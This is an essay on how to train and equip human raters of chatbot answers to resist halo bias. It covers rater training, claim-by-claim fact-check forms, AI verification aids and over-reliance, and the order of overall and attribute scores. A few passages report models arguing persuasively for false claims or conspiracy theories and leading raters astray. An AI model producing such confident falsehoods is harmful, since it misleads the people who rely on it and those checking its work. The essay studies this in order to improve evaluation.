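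This sentence named the feature that misleads people, unlike the general instructions to rate each attribute independently. The improvement is also stronger evidence than a lower correlation, because raters could lower a correlation by spreading out their scores at random, but that would not bring the scores for the two versions of an essay closer together. An evaluator of chatbot answers could try a similar sentence, such as one saying that raters tend to give well-written answers higher scores for correctness, and test it on pairs of answers that differ only in writing quality. The test should also check whether raters overcorrect by marking good prose down.

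### What training does to halo

Gorman and colleagues' data show how training can reduce halo without lowering the correlations between attributes. All the raters watched the same two managers, so true correlation cannot explain why their scores for one manager correlate across attributes. This can only happen because raters who were generous to that manager on one attribute were generous on the others too, through leniency or individual halo. The average correlation was .42 among trained raters and .39 in the control group (both figures include correlations with the overall score). Judged by these correlations alone, training did not reduce halo.

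Both parts of the variance in ratings were nearly two fifths smaller among trained raters than in the control group. The part that came from a rater's general generosity, or from a liking for one of the two managers, was .169 compared with .273. The remainder, which consists of noise and disagreements about single attributes, was .292 compared with .475. The correlation hardly changed because it depends on the ratio between the two parts. Something similar may have happened in Pulakos's accuracy group, where the excess correlation could have stayed high partly because there was less noise to lower it.

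Shared halo is harder to find in these data, but the ratings of one video suggest it. The reference scores for the weaker manager were 2.7 on four attributes and 3.5 on interpersonal sensitivity, the manager's one relative strength, a gap of 0.80. Untrained raters gave sensitivity 2.96 on average, only 0.12 above their average for the other four attributes. Trained raters gave it 3.02, which was 0.32 above. Training therefore helped raters see the strength, but they still missed more than half of it, as one would expect if a poor general impression had lowered the score for most of them. The three experts who set the reference scores could also have rated sensitivity too generously, and one manager is not enough evidence to decide.

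Most of the improvement in accuracy came from ratings of this weaker manager, whom untrained raters tended to rate too generously. Both groups rated the stronger manager with about equal accuracy. Gorman and colleagues suggest giving raters more practice with poor performances. If this holds for model responses, the training set should include plenty of answers with serious errors, especially since untrained raters may see few of them in a batch from a good model. But the study used only one weak manager and one strong one, who differed in more than their performance.

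Training also seems to work better when the anchors are concrete. Accuracy training improved Pulakos's raters on three of the five attributes. One of the three was developing a subordinate, where a high score required behavior visible on the tape, such as setting specific days and times to meet. Training did not help with rapport, where a high score required discussing problems "in a warm and supportive manner". Pulakos offered this explanation only after seeing the results, but it suggests that evaluators can expect more from training on correctness, where the anchors can mention specific errors such as wrong years, than on qualities like warmth or helpfulness.

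### Practice and feedback

Frame-of-reference training combines definitions, discussion, practice and feedback, so a comparison with untrained raters cannot show which component matters. *Feedback on teachers' text assessment* makes the same point about training for essay raters, which has often lasted several days and combined example texts, expert discussion, videos and feedback on accuracy.

*Rater training*, a 2017 experiment, tested parts of the programme separately and used a stricter control group than earlier studies had. Repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on those ratings improved it further. The rest of the training content increased agreement among raters but did not make them more accurate than the control group, so measuring only agreement would have overstated its value. Some of the trained raters' advantage in earlier studies may therefore have come from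 practice alone, since Gorman and colleagues' control group had no practice case and Pulakos's untrained group had no practice at all.

Hoffman and colleagues' result seems to conflict with this, because printed examples helped as much as training even though the raters who saw them had no practice. But the training included only one practice case with feedback, which may be too little to show what practice can do. Raters who judge hundreds of answers could easily be given more practice cases.

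Two essay-scoring experiments in *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy* support spreading practice throughout the rating work. Newly trained raters who received immediate feedback on about a quarter of the responses they scored became more accurate than raters who received none. Some saw a written explanation of the correct score, and others saw a form listing the response's strengths and weaknesses. The form worked at least as well as the explanation, and sometimes better. A similar form would be useful for attribute ratings because it can show raters that an answer is strong on style but weak on correctness.

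Raters may not need a trainer in the room. Raczynski (2014) randomly assigned 66 essay raters to frame-of-reference training in a group or at their own pace, and compared their scores for 50 essays with expert scores. The self-paced version was as effective as the group version, which took more time and money. This makes the training more practical for people who rate chatbot answers from home.

### Raters of model responses

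Evaluators of language models already use parts of these methods. In *MedMeta* (2026), annotators scored model-written conclusions of medical reviews against reference conclusions, using a scale from 0 to 5 with a description of each level. They first worked through examples that gave the correct score, with the reasons for it highlighted, much as in frame-of-reference training. But a single score covered factual accuracy, main findings and nuance, so raters, however well trained, could not report that a conclusion was accurate but lacked nuance.

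For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the researchers gave pilot tests to four professional annotation teams on research reports and five on coding tasks, then hired the most accurate team for each. Both scored above 90%. The annotators then judged whether a model's output met one specific requirement at a time, yes or no, and were told not to score its overall quality. The chosen teams probably had some luck on the pilot, so testing them on new items with known answers would give a fairer estimate of their accuracy.

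Raters may still disagree after calibration. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) had experts rate conversations for skill in resolving conflict and managing projects. After several rounds of calibration, their agreement was only between .45 and .64 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These skills are similar to the attributes rated in the personnel experiments, and agreement may have been low because such attributes are hard to define.

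*RubricBench* (2026) reports the clearest recent result on accuracy, which concerns the content of rubrics. Two experienced annotators chose the better of two responses in 100 cases. Their choices matched the reference choice 92% of the time when they used rubrics written by people, but only 61% of the time when they used rubrics written by a language model. Guessing would give 50%. A bad rubric can evidently mislead competent raters. However, the human-written rubrics came from the same benchmark as the reference choices, so both may reflect the same view of what makes a response better. The annotators also made a single overall choice in each case, so the experiment did not measure halo between attributes.

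The training experiments used conditions quite unlike chatbot evaluation. Most of the raters were students, many of whom had never formally rated anyone. That may not matter much, since crowd workers are often new to rating too, and the employees in Rosales Sánchez and colleagues' second test also improved. The difference in material matters more. After a 15-minute video, raters have to remember what the manager did, and training may help partly by teaching them what to notice and helping them recall it. Raters can reread a written answer on the screen, so training could help less with chatbot answers than *d* = 0.50 suggests. The gains in essay scoring are a better guide, because raters there also have the text in front of them.

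Hardly any of these results come from ordinary working conditions, because reference scores are difficult to obtain there. They are easier to obtain for chatbot answers than they were for managers. An evaluator can write answers with a planned profile of attribute scores, as Borman did with scripts, and mix them into the normal work without identifying them to the raters. The raters' scores on these answers would show whether the training lasts, and whether it helps with each attribute or only with the general level.

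Raters who closely watched the tape of a manager could also see everything they needed, such as whether the manager had set a date for the next meeting. A rater judging the canal answer can know the scale and have practised on fifty answers, and still not know the correct date.

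## Checking tools for correctness: experiments with known errors

A rater can judge how well the canal answer is written by reading it, but checking whether it is correct requires picking out its claims, searching for each one and deciding which sources to trust. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), crowd workers took nearly two and a half minutes to judge the accuracy of a single sentence by the chatbot Gemini, so an answer of fifteen sentences would take more than half an hour. Specialist material can take far longer. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that verifying a single claim in a research report by a language model can take hours.

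A rater who skips this work still has to score correctness, and the easiest things to base the score on are the fluency and confidence of the prose. This is the weak form of halo. Raters probably share much of it, so separate rater pools won't remove it, but giving raters the missing information might.

### Permission to search is not enough

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how well crowd workers find factual errors when they also judge other attributes. Language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of workers marked each response yes or no for ten kinds of error, including factual errors, irrelevance, repetition and self-contradiction, while a different group gave overall scores. Four workers judged each response for errors, and the researchers used the most common verdict.

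To check that workers were paying attention, the researchers sometimes showed them a response that the same model had written for another prompt. The instructions told workers to mark such a response down for relevance but not for factuality, since a recipe for sloe gin is just as accurate under a question about bicycles as under one about gin. Workers noticed the mismatch, rating the misplaced response below the one next to it more than 97% of the time, and they correctly didn't penalise it for repetition or formatting. But they also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in misplaced responses.

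Workers may have been right to mark some of the extra factual errors. If a description of a kettle appears under a request about a tent, "it holds two litres" is false of the tent. The extra self-contradictions are harder to explain this way, because whether a response contradicts itself doesn't depend on the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers quickly decided a response was bad and then expected it to contain errors.

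In a second experiment, the three researchers varied the tone by giving the models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if they knew it well. A third group of workers rated how assertive the responses were, which confirmed that the instructions had worked. The researchers also checked 300 responses themselves, about 60 in each style. The table shows how many responses the workers and the researchers each marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

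| Style of the response | Crowd workers | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Highly assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the prose became more assertive, the workers marked fewer errors and the researchers marked more. Even if every response the workers marked contained an error, they found only about a fifth of the errors in normal responses and a tenth in highly assertive ones. In cautious responses, they may have found more than half. Workers also missed more misrepresentations of information from the prompt when responses were assertive.

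The researchers' own figures rest on only about 60 responses per style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is roughly two responses, too few to conclude that assertive answers were less accurate. The evidence for halo is that the workers' figure halved while the researchers' figure did not fall. Hosking and colleagues concede that their checks were not strictly unbiased. Taking the most common verdict also means that one worker who looks up a date is outvoted by three who don't. That would lower the workers' figures for every style, but it wouldn't explain why tone made such a difference.

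The workers had instructions to check the facts using Wikipedia or Google. However, they recorded only a yes or a no, so we can't tell whether a worker who answered "no" had searched for ten minutes or not at all.

The models in that study date from 2023 and made errors that current models would avoid, but more recent work has found that even experts still miss errors. Huang and colleagues recruited specialists with PhD-level training to check claims in research reports on questions from their own fields. The claims included hidden test items, and the researchers had planted errors in 120 of the 143 items in the final test set. The specialists knew that hidden tests existed and that their full pay depended on them, yet they judged only 60.8% of the items correctly. Rejecting every item would have scored 84%. Because only 23 items had no planted error, most of the specialists' mistakes must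 have been false claims that they accepted.

### Making the check part of the task

A tool can require what the instructions in Hosking and colleagues' study only requested. For the canal answer, the rater might have to complete a form like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The canal opened in 1859. | Encyclopedia entry: "opened in November 1869" | False |
| It joins the Mediterranean and the Red Sea. | Map in the same entry | True |
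| A company founded by Ferdinand de Lesseps built it. | Company history | True |

Each row needs a claim that the rater can check on its own. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) requires a claim to state one indivisible fact, keep the original meaning, be worth verifying, and make sense without the surrounding text. "It opened that year" fails the last requirement, because a rater who sees it alone can't tell what opened or when.

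The evidence column matters because it shows when a rater has skipped the search. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), volunteers who judged short answers recorded their sources, reasons and time spent along with each label. The rule for unverified claims matters too. In *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory*, annotators could call a sentence factual only if they found sources for every claim in it. Under that rule, a rater who hasn't searched has no grounds for marking the opening date as true, however confidently the response states it.

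Raters can check some answers more firmly by running code on test cases instead of judging whether it looks professional, or by comparing a solution's final number with a reference answer. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, describes a system that checks financial claims against company filings and tests the arithmetic with a logic solver. The system accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the comparison systems accepted between 6 and 92.

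Once the rows are complete, the evaluator can compute the correctness score by a fixed rule, so the rater never has to give one. The rater's impression of the whole answer can then affect the score only by changing the verdict in a particular row, which is difficult when the source beside it contains a specific fact, such as the year 1869. Raters who list the claims themselves can still miss one because the prose reads smoothly, so it may help to have someone else make the list.

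A common rule scores an answer by the share of its claims that are true. If the canal answer makes twelve claims and only the opening date is false, it scores 92%, even though the opening date was the one thing the user asked for. The anchored rubric from earlier, which gives this answer a 2, fits better. To apply it, someone has to mark which claim answers the question before the checking starts.

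*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared clause-by-clause checking with ratings of whole texts. Raters judged whether summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical articles were faithful to the source. Some gave each summary a single rating. Others marked every clause as faithful or unfaithful, and the score was the percentage of faithful clauses. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between raters' scores for the same story summary was 18.5 with single ratings and 6.8 with clause checks. For the biomedical summaries, the figures were 11.8 and 7.3.

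Part of that improvement comes from averaging. Chance mistakes partly cancel out across thirty yes-or-no verdicts, so their average varies less than a single rating. Different people had also supplied the single ratings of the stories. Without reference scores, the study can't show that the clause checks were more accurate. Both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order, which suggests that an evaluator who only wants to rank systems may not need clause checks.

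Krishna and colleagues found that checking a random half of the clauses ranked the summaries almost as well as checking every clause (a rank correlation of .89). Checking half is therefore reasonable for comparing models, but it is a poor way to find a particular error. A rater who checks half of the canal answer's claims has a 50% chance of not checking the date. If three raters each draw their half independently, there is still a one in eight chance that none of them checks it.

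Annotators work faster when they already have the evidence. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two annotators audited 20 complete records of how research agents searched the web and wrote up their findings. The annotators had the relevant web pages in front of them and filled in one spreadsheet row per item. Each judged about 8,800 items at 10 to 20 seconds apiece, which took 25 to 50 hours, and their agreement was high (Cohen's kappa of .83). Jain and colleagues' crowd workers needed around ten times as long per sentence, though a sentence can contain several claims and the workers had to find their own sources.

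### Errors that claim checks miss

Suppose someone asks when the Suez Canal opened and gets the reply, "Work on the canal began in 1859 and took ten years of hard labour." Every claim is true, and a careful reader can work out the answer. If the reply stopped after "1859", it would still be true, but the reader would probably wrongly conclude that the canal opened that year. *SoK* calls this a real limit on formal checking, since a sound claim can still mislead people through what they infer from it. An evaluator could add a question to the form asking what a reader who trusts the answer would now believe about the thing they asked.

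Raters who check only what an answer contains also can't mark what it leaves out. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) started instead from a reference summary, which they split into single facts. Crowd workers then marked which of those facts appeared in a model's summary. Their agreement was about .75 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect, compared with .66 and .49 among crowd workers in two earlier collections. The method catches missing facts but not invented ones, so an evaluator who cares about both has to check in both directions. It also relies on the reference summary including the right facts.

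In the same study, when raters judged summaries against the article without such a structure, their scores followed their general preferences, which took no account of what the article said and favoured longer summaries. These scores had almost no correlation with ratings based on a reference.

Methods for splitting an answer into claims differ in how many claims they find, and automated methods miss some. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison in which one method found 20.2 claims in the average biography and another found 32.9. A biography with one false claim would score 95% under the first method and 97% under the second, so scores are comparable only if the same method produced them. When *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) examined two sentences in detail, the automated methods missed many claims that the researchers had found by hand.

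Splitting text into separate claims may not help automated fact-checkers. *MiniCheck* (2024) found no consistent gain in accuracy at two to four times the cost. I know of no reason to assume that this result applies to people, who might benefit more because they can skip a date in the middle of a paragraph but have to do something about a date in its own row.

### Search results and explanations

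A tool can also do some of the searching for the rater, then show either just the passages it found or its reasoning and verdict as well. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared these options with 80 crowd workers in five groups. Each worker judged 20 short claims that other people had written to be hard to verify, half of which were false. One group saw only the claims. The other four groups also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, an explanation by ChatGPT that said whether the claim was true, two explanations arguing opposite sides, or the passages and the single explanation together.

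Workers without help were right 59% of the time. Passages raised this to 73% and explanations to 74%, and explanations were much faster, at 1.0 minute per claim instead of 2.5. On those figures, a busy evaluator would choose the explanations. The results look different once they are divided by whether ChatGPT's explanation had reached the right verdict:

| What workers saw | Accuracy when the explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
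|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than if they had guessed. This is called *over-reliance*, which means following a tool's verdict even when you would have done better without it. Workers often said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the topic. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Like a fluent chatbot answer, the explanation seems to have led people to accept confident prose in place of evidence.

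Adding the passages didn't solve this. Workers who had both the passages and the explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim, and when the explanation was wrong, they were still less accurate than workers who had only the passages. Showing arguments for and against a claim reduced over-reliance, but lowered accuracy when the single explanation would have been right. ChatGPT could argue convincingly for a false claim. In one case it supported the claim that a baseball manager ranked third for career wins by repeating it as fact, when the manager ranked fifth.

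ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, and its explanations were right for only 78% of the claims. Compared with passages, an explanation raised raters' accuracy by 8 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 19 when it was wrong, so explanations would help more on average if they were wrong less than about 30% of the time. A current model's error rate should be well below that. But raters would still be no better at correcting the tool, and they are least likely to catch the errors that remain. If the tool is built on the same model that wrote the answers, it may also share that model's mistakes.

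Better models may also be better at defending falsehoods. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with models that argued for or against it. Across several frontier models, they found that arguing for the true side did not consistently change average belief more than arguing for the false one, and people rated the models that promoted the conspiracy as more informative. These conversations were about contested beliefs, though, and a rater can check a date much more easily.

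### Newer tests of checking tools

Jain and colleagues ran a larger version of the comparison on sentences from Gemini's real responses. Their tool split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They compared groups shown this material in nine different ways with a group that didn't have the tool. Each group had about 72 people, and all could search the web themselves, so the experiment measured what the tool added to people's own searching.

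The analysis covered the 280 sentences on which the tool was least confident, and the tool was right about only 60% of them, which makes this a severe test. Only the version that showed search results and selected quotations, without reasoning or a verdict, significantly improved overall accuracy. When the tool's hidden verdict was right, raters using this version scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for those without the tool. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5%, so the quotations did not reduce accuracy. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdicts scored 86% when the tool was right, but significantly worse than people without it when it was wrong.

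Search results without the selected quotations made no difference, and neither did two opposing arguments. Raters may have ignored them. The opposing arguments were twice as long as any other version.

The benefit had disappeared when Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters. Accuracy without the tool on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences, the quotations no longer helped significantly, and the full display with verdicts and confidence levels made raters less accurate. The researchers attribute the change to practice. Raters across the groups also worked at about half the original speed, so some of the improvement may have come from checking more carefully.

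In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to hard questions, each with a short explanation. On questions where the model was least confident, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 points when the model was right and a non-significant 5.3 points when the model was wrong. The researchers call this over-reliance, but it is milder than what Si and colleagues found, since wrong suggestions didn't push people below their unaided accuracy. Still, people tended to fix on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

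They also tried splitting questions into smaller ones and giving people the ones the model was unsure about. This avoided the imbalance, and accuracy rose on questions about long texts and questions that needed a web search, but fell sharply on graduate-level science questions. Splitting made no difference when people had to spot deception in conversations, because the smaller questions covered the topic of the conversation and not whether anyone was being deceptive. A correctness form could fail in the same way if its rows cover every background fact about the canal but not the date.

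The most encouraging result comes from Huang and colleagues' specialists, who first judged the claims alone. Wherever an AI agent disagreed with them, they then saw its verdict and evidence and decided whether to change their minds. Their accuracy on the hidden items rose from 60.8% to 80.4% after the first agent, and to 90.9% after two stronger ones. The first agent was right on about 73% of the items, so the specialists and the agent did better together than either did alone. The specialist had been right and the agent wrong on 23 of the 143 items, and the specialist switched to the wrong verdict on only four of those.

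These specialists may have avoided over-reliance because they knew the field, could inspect the evidence, and had already committed to a verdict. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which requiring a decision before showing the AI's advice reduced over-reliance. However, the specialists also had more time with each disputed claim, and no group took a second look without an agent, so some of the 30-point gain could have come from looking again.

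Model-written critiques are another form of help. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people who read critiques alongside summaries found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. Whether correctness scores would improve also depends on how often the critiques persuaded people to report flaws that weren't there. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people assessed critiques, and then critiques of critiques. In one test on school mathematics, the model's own answers were right 46% of the time. People reached 53% when they critiqued the answers and 56% when they critiqued those critiques. On an English test with another model, the average time fell from 22 minutes for answering to 15 for the last stage.

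As tools improve, their remaining errors become smaller and harder for a general reader to notice. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 medical claims that an automated checker had accepted and found five wrong. All five deviated slightly from the guidelines, such as a threshold of 175 heartbeats per minute where the guideline gives 170. Claims on which a second AI judge disagreed were wrong 27.3% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others. With only five errors, these rates are imprecise, but they suggest giving human raters the disputed claims first. Raters would need the guideline itself, because they couldn't tell from the wording alone that 175 should be 170.

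These experiments measured whether help made people more accurate, but they didn't vary the tone of the material being checked. Quotations could improve accuracy on all answers and still leave raters more trusting of assertive ones. To settle this, an evaluator could combine two of the designs by planting the same false date in a cautious and an assertive version of the canal answer, then randomly assigning raters to check one version with or without quoted evidence. If the quotations reduce halo, raters who have them should find the false date about equally often in both versions.

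## Whether the overall score comes first or last: experiments on order

Evaluators often want an overall score as well as attribute scores, so they must decide where to put it on the form or whether to get it from a different rater.

Asking for the overall score first keeps the list of attributes from changing what the rater values. Someone who only wanted to know the year might give the canal answer a 2 overall because the year is wrong. If the same person first rates it 2 for correctness, 5 for relevance and 5 for style, an overall 4 starts to look reasonable because it is the average. Listing the three attributes together suggests that they count equally, which this person would not otherwise have thought.

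Asking for the overall score last keeps it from influencing the attribute ratings, since a rater who has already entered an overall 5 may hesitate to give a 2 for correctness.

Getting the overall score from different people avoids both effects, because they never see the list of attributes and the attribute raters never have to give an overall score. The attribute raters may still form an overall opinion as they read, though, and the evaluator has to pay for more raters.

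### Overall scores after a checklist

Hosking and colleagues collected overall scores from two separate groups of crowd workers. One group scored each response from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The other worked through a checklist of errors, then gave an overall score. Both groups had to imagine being the user and judge how happy they would be with the response. For nearly every type of error, the error marks correlated more strongly with the checklist group's overall scores than with the other group's. Hosking and colleagues conclude that looking for particular errors primed workers, influencing how they then judged the whole response.

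The average scores for the five sources of text hardly changed:

| | Overall score only | Overall score after the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | 3.79 | 3.66 |
| MPT 30B | 3.76 | 3.77 |
| Reference texts | 3.62 | 3.50 |
| Command 52B | 3.59 | 3.51 |
| Command 6B | 3.49 | 3.52 |

Some ranks did change. Hosking and colleagues report that the reference texts, which came with the datasets, got the lowest overall scores, but this is true only of the workers who used the checklist. The other group ranked them third. The bottom three scores after the checklist are within 0.02 of one another, so their order means little. The checklist also didn't make workers consistently harsher. In a second experiment with a slightly different set of models, all five scored a little higher after it, by 0.02 to 0.11.

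Priming could plausibly explain the correlations, but the same people gave the error marks and the later overall scores. A worker who finds an answer irritating may mark an extra error and give a low overall score, even if the checklist has changed nobody's priorities. The earlier model of a score gives a rough size for this effect. If the overall score has the same four parts as an attribute score, and the researchers average four workers' scores, as they did here for the overall scores, the correlation between the overall score and an attribute would be .36 if different people gave the two scores and .41 if the same people gave both. The model fits the error marks only loosely because they were yes-or-no verdicts, but it shows that the correlations could rise without priming.

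The checklist may also have given workers new information. A worker who followed the instruction to look facts up, and found that the canal opened in 1869, would lower the overall score even if they cared no more about accuracy than before. Hosking and colleagues call the checklist workers' overall scores "biased" and the other group's "unbiased", but if the checklist worked this way, the "biased" scores were better informed.

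Researchers could partly settle the matter with data that Hosking and colleagues have released. They would pair one checklist worker's overall score for each response with the other checklist workers' error marks and calculate the correlation, then repeat this with an overall score from the other group. If the checklist worker's score still correlates more strongly with other people's error marks, one person's irritation can't be the reason.

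Planting an error would give a cleaner test. Raters would see the canal answer with either the right year or the wrong one. Half would give only an overall score, and half would complete a checklist first. Suppose the wrong year lowers the average overall score by 0.3 without the checklist and by 0.9 with it. This comparison uses only the overall scores, so the checklist must have changed them. To find out whether it changed raters' priorities or only their knowledge, the researchers would repeat the experiment, this time showing every rater an encyclopedia entry beside the answer with the correct year highlighted. If the checklist still made a difference, it probably made raters care more about accuracy.

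The experiment would also need a third group that gives the overall score before completing the checklist. Hosking and colleagues had no such group, so their results can't show whether recording an overall score first makes an early judgment influence the checklist answers more. The results do suggest that an overall judgment can influence those answers before workers record it, since the checklist workers gave their overall score last and still marked extra self-contradictions in responses that belonged to another prompt.

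### Essay graders who worked in both orders

Singer and LeMahieu (2011), in *The Effect of Scoring Order*, compared the two orders directly, on 257 essays by pupils in grades 6 to 8. They trained 34 experienced teachers together to score six attributes and overall quality on a six-point scale. Six of the teachers, chosen at random, scored the attributes first, and the other 28 gave the overall score first. Three months later, in another place, five new teachers gave the same essays only an overall score and eight gave them only attribute scores.

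| Average score | Attributes first | Overall first | Separate teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3.00 | 2.77 | 2.79 |
| Ideas | 3.22 | 2.89 | 2.88 |
| Organisation | 2.99 | 2.70 | 2.61 |
| Voice | 3.38 | 3.08 | 3.04 |
| Sentence fluency | 3.09 | 2.82 | 2.65 |
| Word choice | 3.06 | 2.80 | 2.75 |
| Conventions | 2.93 | 2.90 | 2.90 |

The overall scores in the second column nearly match those from teachers who gave only an overall score, while those in the first column are significantly higher. Singer and LeMahieu therefore recommend asking for the overall score first.

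The attribute scores suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the six teachers in the first column may well have been lenient. They gave ideas an average of 3.22, while the teachers who scored only attributes gave 2.88. Neither group had given an overall score at that point, so the order of scoring can hardly explain the gap. Random assignment doesn't rule out leniency with so few teachers, and the significance tests treated the essays as the sample, so they don't show whether six other teachers would have done the same. Leniency would also explain why conventions was the exception, since counting spelling mistakes leaves less room for generosity than judging a pupil's voice.

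Singer and LeMahieu suggest another explanation, that teachers look for evidence of accomplishment until they have enough to justify a score, and find more merits when they repeat the search for each attribute. But the teachers who scored only attributes also repeated the search, and their scores were no higher than those in the second column.

Comparing each group's overall score with its own attribute scores removes most of the leniency. The average overall score was 0.11 below the average of the six attributes when the attributes came first, and 0.09 below when the overall score came first. By this measure, the order made a difference of 0.02 on a six-point scale.

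The study reports averages and not correlations between attributes, so it can't show which order produces more halo. The teachers' comments are more informative on that point. Eight teachers thought aloud while scoring, and others answered questionnaires. One who gave the overall score first expected her scores to be fairly consistent and had to remind herself "that the scores did not have to match". One who scored the attributes first said that adding the overall score felt "like icing on the cake". In one transcript, two pages of deliberation about attributes led to a single sentence about the whole essay. Lai and colleagues cite these think-alouds as a reason to ask for the overall score first, but they give some support to each order. Giving the overall score first put pressure on the attribute scores to match it, while giving it last seems to have reduced it to a quick summary of them.

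### The case for delaying the verdict

In MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony recommend the opposite order. Their *mediating assessments protocol* is for decisions such as whether to buy a company. The decision makers choose a handful of key attributes in advance and rate each one on its own evidence. They make no general comments about the deal until all the ratings are on display, unless they discover something that rules it out, such as accounting fraud. They then discuss the deal as a whole and decide. They don't calculate the decision from the ratings, because Kahneman and colleagues think an expert's intuition is valuable once it is well informed.

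The protocol grew out of Kahneman's work for the Israeli army in 1956. Interviewers had been giving recruits a single overall rating, which predicted their later success poorly. Kahneman had them score six attributes instead, including punctuality and sociability. The plain average of these scores predicted performance better than an intuitive judgement from an unstructured interview. An intuitive judgement made after the six scores was also useful, and combining it with the average gave the best prediction.

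Kahneman and colleagues conclude that delaying an intuitive judgement makes it much more accurate. But the new interviewers also used a structured interview with a fixed set of attributes, which could have improved their intuition regardless of when they recorded it. To isolate the effect of the delay, some interviewers would have had to conduct the same structured interview but write down their overall judgement before the six scores. The article's more recent example is a venture capital firm whose members believe the protocol has led to several better investments, though any measurable effect will take years to appear.

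It is also much harder to delay a verdict on a chatbot's answer. A board can work through a long report chapter by chapter, but a rater reads three paragraphs about a canal in a minute or so and has an impression before touching the form. Kahneman and colleagues describe impressions as "quick and sticky". Putting the overall score at the bottom of the form may help because the rater doesn't have to commit to the impression in writing first, but the rater still has it when starting to score the attributes.

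The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different standards of success. Singer and LeMahieu wanted overall scores to match those of raters who give only an overall score. Kahneman wanted judgements that predicted how well recruits would perform. The army's unaided interviewers were bad at predicting this, so matching their ratings more closely would not have been an improvement.

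### Question order in surveys

Survey researchers have often randomised whether a general question comes before or after specific ones, usually in surveys about satisfaction. Thau, Mikkelsen and colleagues (2021) did this in *Question order bias revisited* with 460 people whose organisations had received grants from a Danish government agency. Those who answered the general question first reported lower overall satisfaction than those who answered it last, even though the respondents were professionals with recent and often extensive experience of the agency. The difference was larger than the effect of an embezzlement scandal that hit the agency during the survey. The correlations between specific ratings and overall satisfaction were about the same in both orders.

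An earlier survey of American citizens found the reverse, with lower overall satisfaction when the particular questions came first. Thau and colleagues think the difference may lie in what the questions covered. The Danish survey asked about aspects of one service, and people may have carried their answers over into the general rating (an *assimilation effect*). The American survey asked about separate public services, which people may have used as a standard of comparison for local government as a whole (a *contrast effect*). Correctness, relevance and style are aspects of one answer, so assimilation seems more likely when people rate a chatbot. For example, a rater who scored the canal answer 2, 5 and 5 might carry those scores over and give it a 4 overall.

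The evidence on correlations is mixed too. MeasuringU, a firm that studies user experience, summarises two surveys by Kaplan and colleagues, one of 6,000 military recruiters and one that asked 88 people about their jobs. Average scores were lower when the general questions came first, as in Denmark, but the correlations between answers were higher. An early verdict that spreads to later answers would raise the correlations. However, people may also answer more carefully, and so more consistently, after thinking about the general question, so the higher correlations don't show which order is more accurate.

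None of these effects is reliable enough to correct for. MeasuringU quotes a 1988 description of them as "difficult to predict and sometimes difficult to replicate". Replication Index, a blog about the credibility of psychological research, describes the effect of earlier questions on life satisfaction ratings as small and inconsistent, citing a 2005 meta-analysis.

A shift in the average does little harm to a comparison of two chatbots rated on the same form, because it affects both. But if an evaluator moves the overall score from the top of the form to the bottom when a new model comes out, a gain of a tenth of a point could come from that move alone.

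### Whether correctness should come before style

The order of the attributes may also matter, because raters may treat whatever comes first in a rubric as more important, which psychologists call a *primacy effect*. Ballard (2017) suggests this is one reason raters of language tests attend unevenly to the criteria in a rubric, and notes that no researcher had tested this directly. Singer and LeMahieu point out that their own rubric begins with ideas and organisation and ends with conventions, probably on purpose, and call for research on attribute order. The speech experiment described earlier found no significant overall effect of attribute order, but it compared average ratings and had no attribute like correctness, which a rater may lack the facts to judge.

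Order does affect the scores of language models acting as judges. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-3.5 score four attributes of a summary in one output. Its coherence scores had a rank correlation of .400 with experts' scores when coherence came first and .368 when it came last. A model generates each score with the earlier ones in its context, whereas people can forget or ignore their earlier scores, so this result is only a rough guide to human raters.

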